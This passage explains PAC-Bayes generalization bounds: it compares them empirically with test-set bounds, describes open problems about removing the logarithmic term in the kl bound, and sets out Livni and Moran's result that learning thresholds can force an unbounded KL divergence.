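The kl bound was the loosest of the PAC-Bayes bounds. Catoni's bound, the learned Δ and the conjectured kl bound gave nearly identical averages, so by Corollary 3 a better penalty function could have tightened the bound very little on these tasks. With 40% of the data used for the prior, Catoni's bound and the learned Δ were slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound was at any split. But the binomial tail bound gave the tightest guarantee overall, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing.

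On these tasks, the test-set learner had the tightest guarantee, but the PAC-Bayes learner was more accurate. At the 40% split with N = 30, the test-set learner trained on only 12 examples, while the PAC-Bayes posterior used all 30. The test-set learner's true risk was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes learner.

These results are favourable to PAC-Bayes, because users normally don't have 80,000 similar tasks from which to learn a prior and a penalty function. Langford had earlier found that test-set bounds were tighter on real datasets with about 145 examples. Foong and colleagues also note that choosing the best split after comparing the bounds would strictly require a union bound, which they left out because they only wanted to compare methods. They used only Gaussian distributions and one-dimensional inputs, so the ranking may differ on realistic data.

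### Two open problems

Langford asked in a 2002 thesis whether the logarithmic term in the kl bound could be removed. Maurer proved a lower limit on the moment term of the kl, so removing the logarithm requires a different penalty function or a different proof. Foong and colleagues recast the question for the generic theorem, asking whether some Δ reaches the floor for a given distribution over datasets and, if not, how close one can get.

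If such a Δ always existed, the conjectured kl bound would be valid. The argument above shows that exact equality is impossible when a learner's empirical risk and divergence range over all values. This does not settle Langford's question, because p* could be a valid bound even if no single Δ produces it. The argument also leaves open how close a well-chosen Δ can get to p*.

The other problem is to find a PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to the binomial tail bound when Q = P. The generic theorem cannot provide one, so this needs a new proof technique. A partial remedy is to combine the two kinds of bound. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) splits the expected loss into several terms and uses the binomial tail bound for the last one and a PAC-Bayes bound for the others. This tightens the total bound, but the PAC-Bayes part still does not reduce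 to the binomial tail bound.

Nobody appears to have solved either problem as of late 2026. The closest results on the logarithmic term are these:

- *More PAC-Bayes bounds* proves a version of Catoni's bound that holds for all values of the parameter at once. The resulting bound is equivalent to the kl bound, so it does not remove the cost of choosing the parameter.
- Kuzborskij and colleagues replace the divergence, which takes their bound outside the generic theorem and its floor. Their bound still contains log(2√N/δ).
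- Guan and colleagues remove the term only in a case that the Occam bound already covered, and describe the general question as open.

Hellström and Guedj also call the question open. They report that Casado and co-authors (2024) extended the known result to other families of losses, showing that the extra term grows at most logarithmically with N if N − 1 replaces N in the denominator. Nobody has shown whether a constant extra term would be enough. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) still states the kl bound with log(2√N).

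### A learning problem with an unbounded divergence

Even without the logarithmic term, a bound is useless if the divergence is too large. Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), describe an easy learning problem in which no prior can keep the divergence small. The inputs are natural numbers, and the correct label is −1 up to some unknown threshold and +1 above it. Any rule that picks a threshold consistent with the sample needs fewer than 50 examples to reach a true risk below 1/4 with 99% confidence, however large the numbers are.

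Their result concerns any algorithm that turns m examples into a posterior. For every number K, however large, there is a distribution D with a true threshold such that, for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

KL(Q||P) > K or R_D(Q) > 1/4.

If the algorithm's risk exceeds 1/4 on at most 1% of samples, the divergence must exceed K on at least 5% of samples. This holds even if the prior depends on D, so the difficulty does not come from the user lacking information about the data.

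Livni and Moran have to choose D after seeing the algorithm. If D were fixed first, a short list of thresholds spread across its range would contain a good approximation to the true one, and a learner that used a uniform prior over this list and picked from it would have a small divergence. Using Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure, they show that there is a large set of inputs on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the examples and their labels, and hardly at all on their numerical values. They then let D be uniform on this set, with the threshold in the middle.

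To learn the threshold, the posterior's predictions must jump from mostly −1 to mostly +1 somewhere among the examples. If we move the example at the jump without changing the order of the examples, the jump moves too. Each of the many possible positions gives a different posterior, and no single prior can be close to most of these posteriors.

The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) includes the objection that the paper relies on a PAC-Bayes bound that is far from the tightest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's bound can fail too. The floor of Foong and colleagues supports this reply, because for any fixed N and δ, p* approaches 1 as the divergence grows, even with no training errors. No choice of Δ can therefore make the generic theorem give a useful bound in this case. The result does not directly apply to bounds that use another divergence.

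How much this matters in practice depends on the number of possible inputs, n. The proof shows only that the required sample size grows at least in proportion to log*(n), the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. With base-2 logarithms, this number is only 5 for n = 2^65536. Computers also store inputs with finite precision, and with a uniform prior over 2^64 thresholds, a learner that picks one consistent threshold has a divergence of 44.4. For δ = 0.05, the kl bound is about 63% with 50 examples, which is useless for a problem this easy, but it falls to 5.0% with 1,000.
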